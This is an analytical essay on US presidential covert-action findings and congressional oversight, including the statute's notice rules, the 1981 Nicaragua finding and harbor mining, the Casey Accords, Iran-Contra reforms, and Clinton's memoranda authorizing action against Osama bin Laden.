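# Broad presidential findings and the secret operations they come to cover

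## What a presidential finding is and what makes one broad

A presidential finding is a written, normally secret decision by the President of the United States to authorize a covert action. American law defines covert action as government activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while keeping the role of the United States hidden. Typical examples are paramilitary operations, propaganda and secret support for a foreign political party, and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) usually carries them out. The law has required a finding for the CIA's covert actions since 1974 and for those of every other agency since 1991. The intelligence committees of the House and Senate receive the finding but have no vote on it.

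A finding may cover one operation in one country, or a whole class of operations against enemies nobody has yet identified, until a president cancels it. Under a broad finding, officials can run new operations for years without asking the president for a new decision. The main statute, 50 U.S.C. 3093, does not rule this out.

### Which activities need a finding

Section 3093(e) of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* defines covert action by whether the government intends to hide its own role, even if the activity itself is public. DeVine (2022), in *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*, a guide written for Congress, contrasts this with a clandestine operation, in which the government also conceals the activity.

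The definition of covert action excludes intelligence collection, traditional counterintelligence, diplomacy, military activity and law enforcement, and routine support to other agencies' open work. The Senate Intelligence Committee explained these exceptions in its 1991 report on the bill that became section 3093. A military raid to free hostages is traditional military activity if the government intends to acknowledge it at the time. The secret arms sales to Iran in the 1980s were not diplomacy, regardless of what officials called them, because diplomats do not use such methods. When the CIA gives untraceable help to an open military operation, the help can be a covert action even though the operation is not.

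Activities that fall under these exceptions need no finding, so findings are an incomplete record of what the United States does secretly abroad. The Defense Department generally informs the armed services committees of its secret operations after they have begun, according to DeVine. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018) reports a worry in Congress that the military applies the label "operational preparation of the environment" too broadly and so avoids the intelligence committees.

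Before 1974, no law required presidents to tell Congress about covert action. Dwight Eisenhower therefore had no legal duty to inform anyone outside the executive branch when he authorized the CIA to organize the overthrow of Iran's government in 1953. A signed finding makes one elected person, the president, responsible for the decision. It also protects the president from subordinates. The Senate committee wanted the decision in writing so that no official could later claim an oral approval that nobody else had heard.

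### Section 3093 step by step

The President must first determine that the action is necessary to support "identifiable foreign policy objectives" and important to national security. The next section of the U.S. Code, 3094(c), bars agencies from spending money on a covert action until the finding exists.

The finding itself must meet five conditions.

1. It must be in writing. In an emergency the President may decide first, but someone must record the decision at the time, and a written finding must follow within 48 hours.
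2. It may not approve anything that has already happened, apart from what the President decided under that emergency rule.
3. It must name every department or agency that will pay for the action or take a significant part in it.
4. It must state whether outsiders, such as a foreign government or a private group, will play a significant part.
5. It may not authorize a violation of the Constitution or of any federal statute.

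Several of these conditions are less strict than they first appear. The Senate Intelligence Committee wanted the finding to name the larger body when one belongs to another, so "Department of Defense" can stand for any of its components. The finding must disclose that outsiders will take part, but it need not identify them. On the fifth condition, the committee accepted that some statutes do not apply to the CIA. For instance, a restriction on the Pentagon's open arms transfers would not apply to a secret CIA transfer of the same weapons. The condition does not mention international law. DeVine (2019), in *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*, lists a likely breach of international law among the matters Congress should raise, and separately lists domestic laws that implement treaties.

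After approving a finding, the President must ensure that both intelligence committees receive it in writing as soon as possible and before the action begins. The Senate committee reasoned that its confidential advice has to replace the public debate that normally precedes a major step in foreign policy, and it said that notice on the eve of an operation would defeat that purpose.

In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the President may restrict the finding to eight members of Congress, known as the Gang of Eight: the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee, plus the top Democrat and top Republican in each chamber, one of whom is the Speaker of the House. The President must give written reasons for the restriction. Within 180 days he must either open the finding to all members of the two committees or submit new reasons, and he can renew the restriction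 this way any number of times. While it lasts, the other committee members get only a general description of the finding.

Critics quoted by the Congressional Research Service complain that members briefed in this way cannot take notes, consult their lawyers or talk to committee colleagues. Supporters answer that secrecy protects the operation, and that the eight can take objections straight to the President or use the budget to stop him. The budget argument looks weak, because a leader who wants to cut off money needs votes from colleagues, most of whom would not know what they were voting against. The critics also overstate their case a little, since no statute forbids the leaders from telling the rest of their committees what they heard.

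The President may also notify no one in advance, provided that he informs the committees "in a timely fashion" and explains the delay. Congress did not settle the dispute over how long he may wait. In a 1986 memorandum, the Justice Department claimed "virtually unfettered discretion" for the President over the timing. President George H. W. Bush later promised notice within a few days, but reserved a constitutional right to wait longer. In their 1991 conference report, posted by the Senate Intelligence Committee (2024), House and Senate negotiators rejected the memorandum and endorsed the "few days" reading. They also conceded that if the Constitution does give the President such a right, no statute can take it away.

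### Notice of a significant undertaking

Section 3093(d) governs what happens after the first notice and is probably the most important part of the law for broad findings. The President must ensure that the committees, or the Gang of Eight, are notified in writing of any "significant change" in a covert action and any "significant undertaking" under an existing finding. The Senate Intelligence Committee treated a change as widening the scope of the finding and an undertaking as a major step within that scope.

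Since 2010 the statute has listed six factors that the President must consider in deciding whether a step is a significant undertaking:

1. a significant risk of loss of life;
2. a need to expand existing authorities, including those for research, development or operations;
3. the spending of significant funds or other resources;
4. a duty to notify Congress under the separate rules on intelligence funding;
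5. a significant risk of exposing intelligence sources or methods;
6. a foreseeable risk of serious damage to diplomatic relations if the activity leaked.

The President has to consider these factors, but none of them settles the matter alone. The executive branch therefore decides for itself whether a step in an operation is significant. If it decides that a step is not, it does not have to give the committees separate written notice. The committees then depend on the agencies' general duty to keep them "fully and currently informed", which is limited by "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods.

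The committee's 1991 report describes the President authorizing each significant undertaking. Congress enacted a lighter duty in subsection (d), which requires him to ensure notice of the undertaking. If the finding already covers the operation and lets the CIA director approve it, the text of section 3093 does not require a new presidential signature.

The wording of the finding also determines whether a new step counts as a change or an undertaking. If the finding names one country, moving the work across the border widens the scope, so the move is a change and the President has to authorize it. If the finding's scope is "worldwide", the same move is at most an undertaking and may require no written notice.

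### What Congress left out

Section 3093 sets no end date for findings and does not require them to be renewed. Congress does not vote on a finding, and under section 3091(a)(2) of the U.S. Code, an intelligence activity can begin without the committees' approval. A finding also does not have to name a target, a country or a method.

The only word in the statute that requires precision is "identifiable". The Senate Intelligence Committee chose it to prevent an "overly general or speculative statement of objectives" and to stop officials from inventing a purpose afterwards. It constrains findings with no discernible aim, but probably constrains little else. In the same report, the committee remarked, when explaining the definition of covert action, that American foreign policy interests are so broad that almost any covert operation abroad would serve one of them. "Defeating international terrorism"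 and "preventing the spread of nuclear weapons" are both identifiable objectives, but neither specifies whom a CIA officer should act against, or how.

The wording of Section 3093 also makes it easier to authorize a whole program with one signature. The 1974 law required a finding that "each such operation" was important to national security. Section 3093 instead uses the term "a covert action", which it defines as "an activity or activities".

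The bill that contained these rules put no expiry date on covert action, though Congress knew how to write one. In the same bill, the Senate committee let the Defense Department set up commercial front companies as cover for intelligence collection, but barred any new ones after December 31, 1995. Recent legislation shows little sign of change. The table of contents of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists no section on findings or covert action.

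### How a president changes a finding

Presidents change, extend or cancel an earlier finding through a Memorandum of Notification (MON), a term Section 3093 does not use. The fullest public account of how an MON works is in the Reagan White House's National Security Decision Directive 286 (NSDD 286), which governed what officials then called "special activities".

Under NSDD 286, officials had to bring the President an MON whenever they wanted to substantially change an operation's means or level of resources. They also needed one when there was a significant change in the risks, the operating conditions or the countries significantly engaged, when the finding had become outdated, and when they wanted to cancel it. An MON could not introduce a new national security purpose, because everything in it had to be important for the reasons set out in the earlier finding. It went through the same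 approval process as a finding. Senior members of the National Security Council, the President's forum for foreign and defense policy, first reviewed the draft, which came with a risk assessment.

Under a strict reading of these rules, even a worldwide finding would have to go back to the President once operations spread to a new country. Section 3093 contains no requirement that strict.

NSDD 286 also provided for findings to expire. At least once a year, the same senior group had to review every special activity and recommend which findings to keep, revise or end. Unless the President approved a finding's continuation in writing within 30 days of that review, or directed otherwise, the finding and its MONs lapsed once the agency received notice. Under section 3093, by contrast, a finding stays in force if the President does nothing.

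A directive lasts only as long as presidents choose to keep it, and they can replace it in secret. NSDD 286 is therefore good evidence that an annual lapse is administratively possible, but not evidence of what the White House does today.

### Authorization, notice and review

Congress's knowledge of a covert program is different from approval of it. People who defend such a program often confuse the two when they answer the charge that nobody approved it by pointing out that Congress knew.

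Authorization is the decision that makes it lawful to start and fund an operation. The President makes this decision for covert action, but he can delegate approval of individual operations to lower officials.

Notice gives Congress information and gives the committees a chance to object, but a committee that receives notice and does nothing has not approved the operation. An objection can matter. DeVine quotes L. Britt Snider, a former CIA inspector general, as saying that an operation lasting more than a year will need the committees' support for further money. Under the funding rules, an agency also may not spend money on an activity for which Congress has denied funds.

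Review means checking later whether an operation still makes sense. Section 3093 does not require the President to do this, but the committees can do it themselves. Around 1990 the Senate Intelligence Committee reported a "systematic quarterly review of all covert action programs", with audits by its own staff. A later committee could drop that practice. Snider doubted that attention would last, because members who are satisfied at the first briefing tend to look less closely afterwards. A stronger form is separate review, in which someone who will not carry out the operation makes a fresh decision on it.

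The difference between authorization, notice and review hardly matters when a finding is narrow, because the President has already considered roughly what will happen. A President who signs a broad finding may authorize an operation years before anyone thinks of it. Control over that operation then depends mostly on notice and review, and the law guarantees only notice.

### Six ways a finding can be broad

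Breadth is not a single quantity. A finding can be open on one point and tight on another, and six points seem to matter most: purpose, target, place, means, duration and level of approval. Two invented findings show the range. Here is a narrow one:

> The CIA shall prevent the defense ministry of Country A from buying missile guidance parts through two named trading firms in Country B. It may tamper with shipments and deceive the firms. It may not take any action that risks injury. No third party will take part. I will approve each operation. This finding expires in twelve months.

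And a broad one:

> The CIA and the Department of Defense shall counter the spread of advanced missile technology to governments and groups that threaten the United States. They may take all appropriate measures, worldwide. Foreign partners may take part. The Director of the CIA may approve individual operations.

If both presidents also made the required determination of necessity and importance, both documents plausibly satisfy section 3093. Each is in writing, names the agencies, addresses third-party involvement, and has an identifiable objective.

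| | Question | Narrow finding | Broad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What is the action for? | Stopping one ministry's purchases | Countering the spread of a technology |
| Target | Against whom? | One ministry, two firms | Anyone officials judge to be a threat |
| Place | Where? | Country B | Anywhere abroad |
| Means | By what methods? | Tampering and deception, without risk of injury | "All appropriate measures" |
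| Duration | Until when? | Twelve months | Until a president cancels it |
| Level of approval | Who approves each operation? | The President | The CIA director |

Suppose that six years later, under a new president, CIA officers propose to blow up a warehouse in Country C. A company founded after both findings were signed stores engine parts there for an armed group. The narrow finding does not authorize the attack, because it has expired and never covered the target, the place or the method. The officers need a new finding, so the sitting president has to decide.

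Under the broad finding, the director can sign the order that afternoon. The explosion carries a significant risk of loss of life, so the committees or the Gang of Eight should receive written notice beforehand, unless the president uses his power to delay it. Section 3093 does not require the new president to make any decision about the warehouse itself.

The 48-hour rule already lets a president approve a secret operation orally and write the finding afterwards, so a broad finding mostly reduces the attention the president must give to operations. Speed would be a stronger argument for broad findings if every signature took weeks, since opportunities for secret work can pass quickly.

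Two of the six points have their own names. A standing finding has no end date and supports operations decided on later. A capability finding authorizes a kind of means, such as cyber operations, without tying it to a single foreign policy aim. Capability findings fit the "identifiable objectives" test poorly, though a drafter can usually meet it by adding a list of aims.

The level of approval probably matters more than its place at the bottom of the table suggests. A president who signs a broad finding but keeps the decision on each operation still has to consider the warehouse operation himself. If he delegates those decisions too, the director can use all the latitude that the other five points allow. The same six questions apply to real findings, from Nicaragua in 1981 to the CIA's cyber operations in 2018, but the text is usually secret, so some of the answers have to come from what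 officials later did.

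## The Nicaragua finding of 1981 and the mining of harbors

Before 1974, most of the CIA's covert actions never came before the White House. A Senate investigation estimated that interagency committees had individually reviewed only 14 percent of the agency's several thousand projects since 1961, according to the *Note on U.S. Covert Actions* in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the State Department's official history. The rest were cheap and carried little risk.

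Congress ended this arrangement in December 1974 with the Hughes-Ryan Amendment, which barred the CIA from spending money on operations abroad, except those intended solely to gather intelligence, unless the President found that "each such operation" was important to national security and reported it to Congress. Two months earlier, the Senate had voted 68 to 17 against a much stricter proposal to cut off money for any activity that broke the laws of the country where it took place. Cinquegrana's *Dancing in the Dark* cites senators who objected that they knew too little about covert operations to prohibit them. Hughes-Ryan was partly a way for Congress to learn about these operations, and its Senate sponsor, Harold Hughes, called it temporary.

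*The Impact of the Iran-Contra Matter on Congressional Oversight of the CIA*, by two CIA lawyers, Bruemmer and Silverberg, points out that neither the amendment nor the debates defined "operation". If every project on the old scale had counted as an operation, the President would have had to sign a couple of hundred findings a year, many for trivial things. Morton Halperin of the American Civil Liberties Union told a House committee in 1983 that the CIA had helped El Salvador stamp voters' hands so that nobody could vote twice, and that the government had apparently treated this as a covert action.

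### One signature for a class of operations

The Ford administration dealt with the problem by writing findings for whole classes of activity. *Executive Secrets* (Daugherty, 2004), a history by a former CIA officer, calls them "Worldwide" findings. They covered threats that came from many countries at once, such as terrorism, drug trafficking and hostile intelligence services. Presidents later added the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and Reagan signed a separate finding on terrorism in 1986.

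President Carter would sign a finding that set a broad policy goal. The CIA would then draft a more specific paper, called a "Perspectives", which listed the themes its officers should stress. After the State Department cleared the paper, it went to posts abroad as their instructions. At first, neither the President nor the White House committee on covert action had to see it. From 1978 Carter authorized such activities by adding line items to an existing worldwide finding, but the details still went into the Perspectives.

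This delegated a great deal but limited the risk. According to Foreign Relations of the United States, worldwide findings covered work with agents and foreign contacts the CIA already had, plus some routine training and procurement. An operation needed its own finding or a Memorandum of Notification (MON) if it was riskier, cost much more, or focused on a particular place. The President stopped reviewing small operations but still decided on large ones, which seems sensible if officials judge the risks honestly.

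The intelligence committees still disliked the wording, so Carter merged the worldwide findings into one "Omnibus Finding" with narrower limits, but the committees remained uneasy. Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA under Carter, explained that they were uneasy because an operation can grow considerably under a broad finding, while under a narrow one the CIA has to return to the President whenever the scope changes. Daugherty answers that the White House asks for changes more often than the CIA does, and that Congress receives every MON just as it receives a finding. But an operation that grows within a broad finding may never need an MON, so this doesn't really answer Turner's point.

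Carter increasingly signed findings on single countries or issues, which gave the committees specific proposals to reject. In July 1979 he approved a covert effort against the new Marxist government of Grenada. The Senate committee wrote that its members would not support the effort, and Carter dropped it.

### What Reagan signed

The Sandinistas, a left-wing movement, took power in Nicaragua that month. Carter quickly approved propaganda and other nonlethal help for their democratic opponents. In March 1981 Reagan signed two findings that aimed, among other things, to cut the flow of Cuban arms through Nicaragua to rebels in El Salvador. On December 1, 1981, he signed another that authorized paramilitary operations.

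The government later released a copy with passages blacked out. In it, Reagan (1981), in *Finding Pursuant to Section 662*, declares an operation "in a foreign country", including all necessary support, important to national security. He directs the head of the CIA to report the finding to the intelligence committees and brief them as necessary. The legible words that describe the operation are these:

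> Scope: Central America
>
> Purpose: Support and conduct (…) paramilitary operations against (…) Nicaragua. (…)

The finding covers several countries in a region and authorizes paramilitary operations, with no visible restriction on their size or the harm they may cause. The legible text sets no end date and doesn't make clear who must approve individual operations. Under "Purpose" it gives a method and an adversary, but not what the operations should achieve.

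The blacked-out passages could make the finding narrower than it looks. US Foreign Policy Perspective's *Nicaragua 1982-88*, a secondary account, quotes a wider plan that Reagan approved in late 1981, which called for operations against "the Cuban presence and Cuban-Sandinista support infrastructure in Nicaragua". That phrase would fit the second gap. The same account says the finding was meant to help "facilitate" a new regime. If so, the finding was more ambitious than the public explanation for it, but the legible text isn't enough to confirm this.

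The administration told Congress that the purpose was to stop arms shipments to the Salvadoran rebels. Newspaper readers got a similar account in February 1982, when NZPA-Reuter's *C.I.A. 'plans to stir up Nicaragua'* relayed a *Washington Post* report of a plan to have friendly governments disrupt the guerrillas' supply lines. The shipments were real. Daugherty describes Cuban arms passing through Nicaragua and Soviet help for the Salvadoran rebels. But a legislator could not learn from the stated purpose how large a force the CIA intended to build, or what else the force would do.

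### From five hundred men to an army

The CIA began by paying Argentina to organize and train a unit of 500 men. The program cost about $20 million in each of its first two years. The fighters, who became known as the Contras, grew into a force of several thousand. US Foreign Policy Perspective puts their number at close to 7,000 by the time they were launching raids from Honduras. Bob Woodward of the *Washington Post*, whom Daugherty quotes, wrote that the operation was "totally different" from what CIA briefers had presented to Congress.

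None of this growth clearly took the program outside the legible terms of the 1981 finding, since a force of five hundred or seven thousand men could conduct "paramilitary operations against Nicaragua".

Congress tried to narrow the program through its budget. In 1982 it barred the CIA and the Defense Department from spending money for the purpose of overthrowing the Nicaraguan government. The restriction was weak because the administration could keep supporting the same fighters as long as it gave another purpose. For fiscal year 1984 Congress set a $24 million limit on spending for activities that had the purpose *or the effect* of supporting military or paramilitary operations in Nicaragua, so officials could not avoid the limit by describing their intentions differently.

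Daugherty writes that the Nicaraguan program cost close to $100 million a year by the mid-1980s, but the spending laws that Bruemmer and Silverberg list provided that much only in fiscal year 1987. By either account, the program had become far larger than the one that began in Argentina.

### The mines and the missing notice

In early 1984 the CIA mined Nicaraguan harbors. In September 1983 Reagan had signed another finding, on intercepting Soviet and Cuban arms bound for Nicaragua, so the mining didn't rest on the 1981 finding alone. Harbor mines obstruct arms deliveries, but they also endanger every other ship that uses the port, including those of countries with no part in the conflict. That makes them a poor fit for a program that Congress understood as interdiction.

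Reagan was closely involved in the program. Daugherty gives the example of a White House meeting on May 31, 1983, that Reagan chaired to review the CIA's plan. The dispute over the mining was about what Congress knew. Reagan's involvement makes the mining weak evidence that a broad finding leads officials to act without the President's knowledge.

The dispute over the harbor mining broke out in April 1984, when senators on the Intelligence Committee protested that the CIA had not properly informed them. The CIA replied that it had briefed the committees. Daugherty largely sides with the agency. He is certain that committee staff were briefed and thinks it likely that some members were too, "although probably not in great detail". He adds that members don't always listen, and recalls a congressman who preferred to read the *Los Angeles Times* during briefings.

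The CIA and the senators could both have been telling the truth. If the CIA mentioned the mines only briefly in a long briefing, it could say it had informed the committee even though most senators had missed it. Inattentive members deserve some of the blame, but the agency knew which part of its program was most likely to cause an international incident and could have made sure the senators knew about it.

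Both sides could find support in the law. Since 1980 the CIA had been required to keep the committees informed of "any significant anticipated intelligence activity". When the Senate set up its committee in 1976, it had explained that this phrase excluded the "day-to-day implementation" of programs already adopted. Under a finding for paramilitary operations across Central America, the CIA could present almost any attack as implementation.

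The senators still had the better argument. The 1976 explanation also covered activities that could affect relations with other countries, and mining a harbor plainly could. In the debate that year, Senator Strom Thurmond cited the mining of Haiphong harbor during the Vietnam War as an example of what the executive should report.

In October 1984 Congress barred the CIA from spending money on military or paramilitary operations in Nicaragua. The ban limited the program far more than any later rule about findings did, but it applied to only one country and Congress had to keep renewing it. Congress allowed humanitarian aid in 1985 and military aid again in October 1986.

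### The Casey Accords

The Senate committee also wanted a more general remedy. On June 6, 1984, William Casey, the head of the CIA, signed an agreement with the committee's two leaders, Barry Goldwater and Daniel Patrick Moynihan. It became known as the Casey Accords.

Casey accepted that the CIA had to keep informing the Senate committee after presenting a new finding. He would also report any planned activity that the President or another higher authority had approved, including any that substantially changed the scope of an operation. For each covert action, the committee would tell him which steps it wanted to hear about even if nobody above the CIA had to approve them, and he would add any others he reasonably believed it would want to know about. Briefings had to cover political risks and possible treaty problems.

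In a later report, the committee listed factors that could make a step significant in its own right, including political sensitivity, possible harmful consequences and the involvement of American personnel, and the mining would easily have qualified.

This agreement was the first of the reforms to address the breadth of findings, though only indirectly. Reagan could still write a finding as loosely as before, but the CIA now had to report important steps under it. The agreement was informal and required the CIA to report only to the Senate committee. It also relied on Casey to judge what the senators would want to know, shortly after the CIA and the committee had disagreed about that.

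Cinquegrana, a Justice Department lawyer, objected that the Accords were hopelessly vague. In his reading, the committee could claim a right to be told about any part of a covert action that might go wrong or have consequences abroad. He has a point, since officials can't reliably follow a rule whose limits they learn only after a dispute. But it's hard to see how the committee could have written a complete list in advance, because senators don't know what to ask about when a finding permits unspecified operations.

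### The 1986 addendum

After a review, Casey and the committee's new leaders, David Durenberger and Patrick Leahy, signed a much more concrete addendum in June 1986. In any military or paramilitary covert action, the CIA would report when it first supplied significant military equipment, or significantly changed the amount or quality. It would also report the first supply of equipment that outsiders could identify as American, and any significant change in the role of American personnel. Cumming (2006), in *Covert Action*, notes that the rule on first supplies applied even when the supply didn't need separate approval from the President or another higher authority.

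The addendum also required the CIA to explain any substantial, non-routine support it received from another agency or a foreign government. The committee would also be told if the President waived a provision of an executive order on covert action.

The addendum suited the way the Contra program had grown better than the other reforms did. A force can get larger and better armed over several years without anyone making a decision that looks like a new operation. The addendum required notice based on changes in weapons and personnel, which officials can count, but it left them to decide which changes were "significant".

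It also depended on Casey's good faith. When he signed it, the CIA was helping to ship missiles to Iran under a finding that Reagan had signed in January, with instructions not to tell Congress.

### What Iran-Contra added

Congress wrote the 1991 Act as it did because of the Iran operation. In 1985 and 1986 the United States secretly sold weapons to Iran to try to free American hostages in Lebanon, and some officials used part of the proceeds to support the Contras while Congress was restricting aid to them.

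In November 1985 an airline that the CIA secretly owned carried missiles to Iran without any finding. The agency's deputy director, John McMahon, stopped further flights until the President signed one. Reagan apparently did so on December 5, but his national security adviser, John Poindexter, later testified that he had destroyed the only signed copy. The Los Angeles Times' *Text of Reagan ‘Finding’ That OKd Arms Sale* (1987) reproduces the finding of January 17, 1986, which cited "extreme sensitivity and security risks". Congress heard nothing for another ten months, until after a Lebanese newspaper revealed the sales.

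These findings were late or hidden, but they weren't especially broad, because each concerned one operation with one country. Unsurprisingly, the reforms concentrated on paperwork and timing.

The first reform was Reagan's own directive on covert action, *NSDD 286*, issued in October 1987. It banned retroactive findings and called for the President to make an informed judgment of an operation's usefulness "in particular circumstances". That requirement was relevant to how broad a finding could be, because a President can hardly make such a judgment about operations nobody has yet proposed. Daugherty writes that George H. W. Bush and Clinton kept the directive without substantive changes.

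Congress spent most of its effort on how long a President may delay notice. In 1988 the Senate passed a bill setting a 48-hour limit. Daugherty describes this limit as law, but Cumming reports that the House never voted on it. In 1990 both chambers passed a wider bill, and Bush refused to sign it. He objected to the expectation, stated in the accompanying report, that notice would come "within a few days". The bill would also have counted a US request that a foreign government or private citizen carry out a covert action as a covert action itself. Congress removed that provision and revised the report, and Bush signed the new version in 1991.

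Most of the 1991 Act's requirements address problems from the Iran affair. The conditions on the finding itself, such as the ban on approving past actions, govern its form, and the rules on notifying Congress mainly concern timing. Only two provisions address breadth. One is the test of "identifiable" objectives, and the other is the duty to report significant changes and undertakings, an idea taken from the Casey Accords. The statute omits the specific triggers in the Accords' addendum, such as the first delivery of significant military equipment.

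To meet the requirements of the 1991 Act, Reagan's 1981 finding would need little more than a stated objective, such as stopping the flow of arms to El Salvador, and a line on who would take part. It could still give its scope as "Central America" and its means as "paramilitary operations". The mining of the harbors would now require written notice to Congress, but the force's growth from 500 fighters to 7,000 might not if it happened a few hundred men at a time.

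## The memoranda on Osama bin Laden, 1998 to 2000

President Clinton authorized covert action against Osama bin Laden in small steps, signing at least five Memoranda of Notification (MONs) between August 1998 and December 1999. Each one allowed particular partners of the CIA to act against bin Laden or the men around him. *Responses to Al Qaeda's Initial Assaults*, a chapter in the 9/11 Commission's final report, describes most of the memoranda in detail but paraphrases them instead of printing them. The exact wording matters because the officials who worked with the memoranda later disagreed about whether they permitted killing.

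### The finding Clinton inherited

Clinton could already rely on a much broader finding that Ronald Reagan had signed in 1986, which authorized covert action against terrorism worldwide. Clinton's memoranda probably built on it. The 9/11 Commission devoted one sentence to the finding, writing that it "probably provided adequate authority" for a raid the CIA planned in 1998.

Much of the CIA's work against terrorists in these years followed two general directives that Clinton issued in 1995 and 1998. The agency helped seize suspects abroad and deliver them to the United States or a third country, a practice called rendition. It also encouraged foreign security services to arrest or harass suspects under their own laws. According to *Intelligence Policy*, a 9/11 Commission staff statement, CIA director George Tenet testified that 70 terrorists had been "rendered and brought to justice" before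 the September 11 attacks.

These methods worked best where the local government cooperated. Bin Laden had moved in May 1996 to Afghanistan, where the Taliban sheltered him and the United States had no resident diplomats or intelligence officers. To reach him, the CIA needed Afghan fighters, whose operations could easily end in deaths. Clinton's lawyers wrote the individual memoranda for operations of this kind.

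### The raid on Tarnak Farms

By the fall of 1997, the CIA's bin Laden unit had a plan to capture him using Afghan tribal fighters the agency had recruited. The fighters would enter Tarnak Farms, a walled compound of about 80 buildings near Kandahar, at night. They would seize bin Laden, hide him for up to a month and hand him over for trial. The CIA rehearsed the operation four times.

On May 18, 1998, CIA managers reviewed a draft Memorandum of Notification for the raid. The 1986 finding probably made it unnecessary, but the 9/11 Commission suggests that the managers wanted something on paper to show that the CIA was not acting on its own.

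James Pavitt, the second-ranking official in the CIA's operations directorate, worried that people would be killed and apparently thought the plan looked slightly like an assassination. The plan would also cost several million dollars, which Pavitt didn't want to take from his existing budget or request from the congressional committees. The CIA's leaders cleared the draft despite his doubts and sent it to the National Security Council (NSC).

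Eleven days later the CIA told its officers in the field to stand down. Several officials thought the White House had made the decision, but Tenet said he had made it alone, on the advice of his senior operations officers. Clinton's national security adviser, Sandy Berger, remembered it similarly. The cable to the field cited the danger to civilians and to the tribal fighters, and the recriminations that would follow if bin Laden died. Gary Schroen, the lead CIA officer in the field, put the chance of capturing or killing him at about 40 percent, and the agency's Counterterrorist Center put the chance of success at 30 percent. A lack of legal authority did not stop the raid in any of these accounts.

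### Five memoranda in sixteen months

On August 7, 1998, al Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. Clinton responded on August 20 with cruise missiles, some of them aimed at a camp where he hoped to kill bin Laden. Bin Laden had probably left a few hours earlier. Clinton also signed the first of the memoranda as part of this response.

| Date | Who could act | Against whom | Capture or kill |
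|---|---|---|---|
| August 1998 | Afghan tribal fighters | Bin Laden and his associates | Capture, with lethal force only in self-defense |
| December 24, 1998 | The same fighters | Bin Laden and his lieutenants | Killing allowed if capture was not feasible |
| February 1999 | The Northern Alliance, Afghan rebels fighting the Taliban | Bin Laden | Ambiguous, after changes by Clinton |
| July 1999 | Several foreign governments | Bin Laden and his principal lieutenants | Capture, and reportedly one tightly limited operation that would have killed bin Laden |
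| December 1999 | Foreign proxies | Bin Laden's lieutenants | Capture, with lethal force if necessary |

The memorandum Clinton signed on Christmas Eve 1998 went furthest, permitting the killing of bin Laden if the CIA and the fighters judged capture impossible. Early drafts allowed only capture and would have paid the fighters only if they took him alive. On December 21, CIA leaders asked for language that would pay the fighters whether they captured or killed him. Berger and Tenet then agreed to go beyond that request and add the provision on killing. Two government lawyers who worked on the memoranda told the 9/11 Commission that the provision didn't violate the executive order banning assassination. The administration argued that, under the law of armed conflict, killing someone who posed an imminent threat was self-defense.

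Tenet's instructions added that the fighters had to avoid killing others unnecessarily, and could not kill or abuse bin Laden or his lieutenants if they surrendered. The CIA would not pay the fighters if they broke these rules. A field officer read them the instructions word for word, and they replied that they would try to take bin Laden alive.

In February 1999 Tenet asked for permission to give the Northern Alliance the same guidance. Clinton crossed out key language he had approved in December and wrote in something more ambiguous. He later told the Commission that he couldn't remember why, and nobody else it interviewed could explain the change. Tenet thought it made no difference, because he read the new text as a return to the terms of August 1998.

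The memoranda also affected what Congress learned. The White House briefed congressional leaders on the December 1998 memorandum. According to the staff of the 9/11 Commission, presidents often handle significant actions under a finding this way. If the CIA had relied on the 1986 finding alone, Congress would have learned of a new partner or a new permission to kill only if officials classed it as a significant undertaking.

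### Two readings of the same orders

Clinton and Berger told the 9/11 Commission that the president's intent had been clear and that he wanted bin Laden dead. Berger asked why a government prepared to kill him with cruise missiles would refuse to kill him through covert action.

However, every CIA official the Commission interviewed on this point, from Tenet to the officer who briefed the agents in the field, recalled understanding the orders as instructions to capture bin Laden. They believed that, apart from one defined contingency, they could kill him only during a credible attempt to capture him. Tenet said the rules for covert action were quite different from those for the military.

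The CIA's reading fits most of the memoranda better. Clinton approved explicit permission to kill in December 1998, but he removed it from the next memorandum himself, and his lawyers later returned to the capture language of August 1998. These changes would be strange if he wanted bin Laden dead by any available means. The White House's reading is better supported in the case of the tribal fighters, since Tenet told them in a message that they could kill bin Laden if they could not capture him. Tenet later said he didn't recall the episode.

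Secrecy probably contributed to the confusion. The secretaries of state and defense, the attorney general and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff learned of the December 1998 memorandum from the NSC's legal adviser, and none could keep a copy. A year later, when an NSC official sent the CIA a new draft, she cited only the memoranda of August 1998 and July 1999 as precedents, according to the notes to the 9/11 Commission report. A CIA lawyer working from that list would naturally have concluded that capture was still the rule.

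Neither CIA nor White House officials remember the agency complaining to the White House that its authority was too narrow or unclear. Some CIA officers might also have resisted clearer permission. Two senior CIA officers told the Commission's staff that they would have opposed anything resembling an assassination, and one of them, a former head of the Counterterrorist Center, said he would have refused a direct order to kill bin Laden.

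### Why nobody reached him

The wording of the memoranda did not affect three later chances to kill bin Laden, because all three involved cruise missiles, and an open military strike does not require a presidential finding.

On December 20, 1998, intelligence reports indicated that bin Laden was spending the night in a house in Kandahar. The regional commander, General Anthony Zinni, predicted that a missile strike would cause well over 200 civilian casualties, while an officer on the Joint Staff estimated about half that number. Clinton's senior advisers decided not to recommend a strike. Later reports appeared to show that bin Laden had left before the missiles could have arrived.

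In February 1999 the CIA tracked bin Laden to a desert hunting camp used by visitors from the United Arab Emirates. Policymakers feared that a strike might kill an Emirati prince. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, doubted the intelligence, but Schroen thought it very reliable. Bin Laden moved on before anyone ordered a strike.

The 9/11 Commission regards May 1999 as probably the best chance to strike bin Laden. The CIA's Afghan sources reported on his movements around Kandahar for five days and nights. A senior military officer who expected the order to fire called it "a fat pitch, a home run". He later heard that Tenet had put the odds of the intelligence being right at 50-50. Tenet remembered the intelligence as coming from a single uncorroborated source, but the Commission found several sources. Faulty intelligence had just led the United States to bomb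 the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which may have made officials more cautious. The decision not to fire looks like a mistake, but broader covert action authority would not have prevented it.

The tribal fighters reported about half a dozen occasions when they had considered attacking bin Laden. They said they had not attacked because he had taken another road or had too many guards. On one occasion, they said, they had heard women and children in his convoy and had held back, as CIA guidelines required. Pavitt did not know whether the ambushes they reported had ever taken place.

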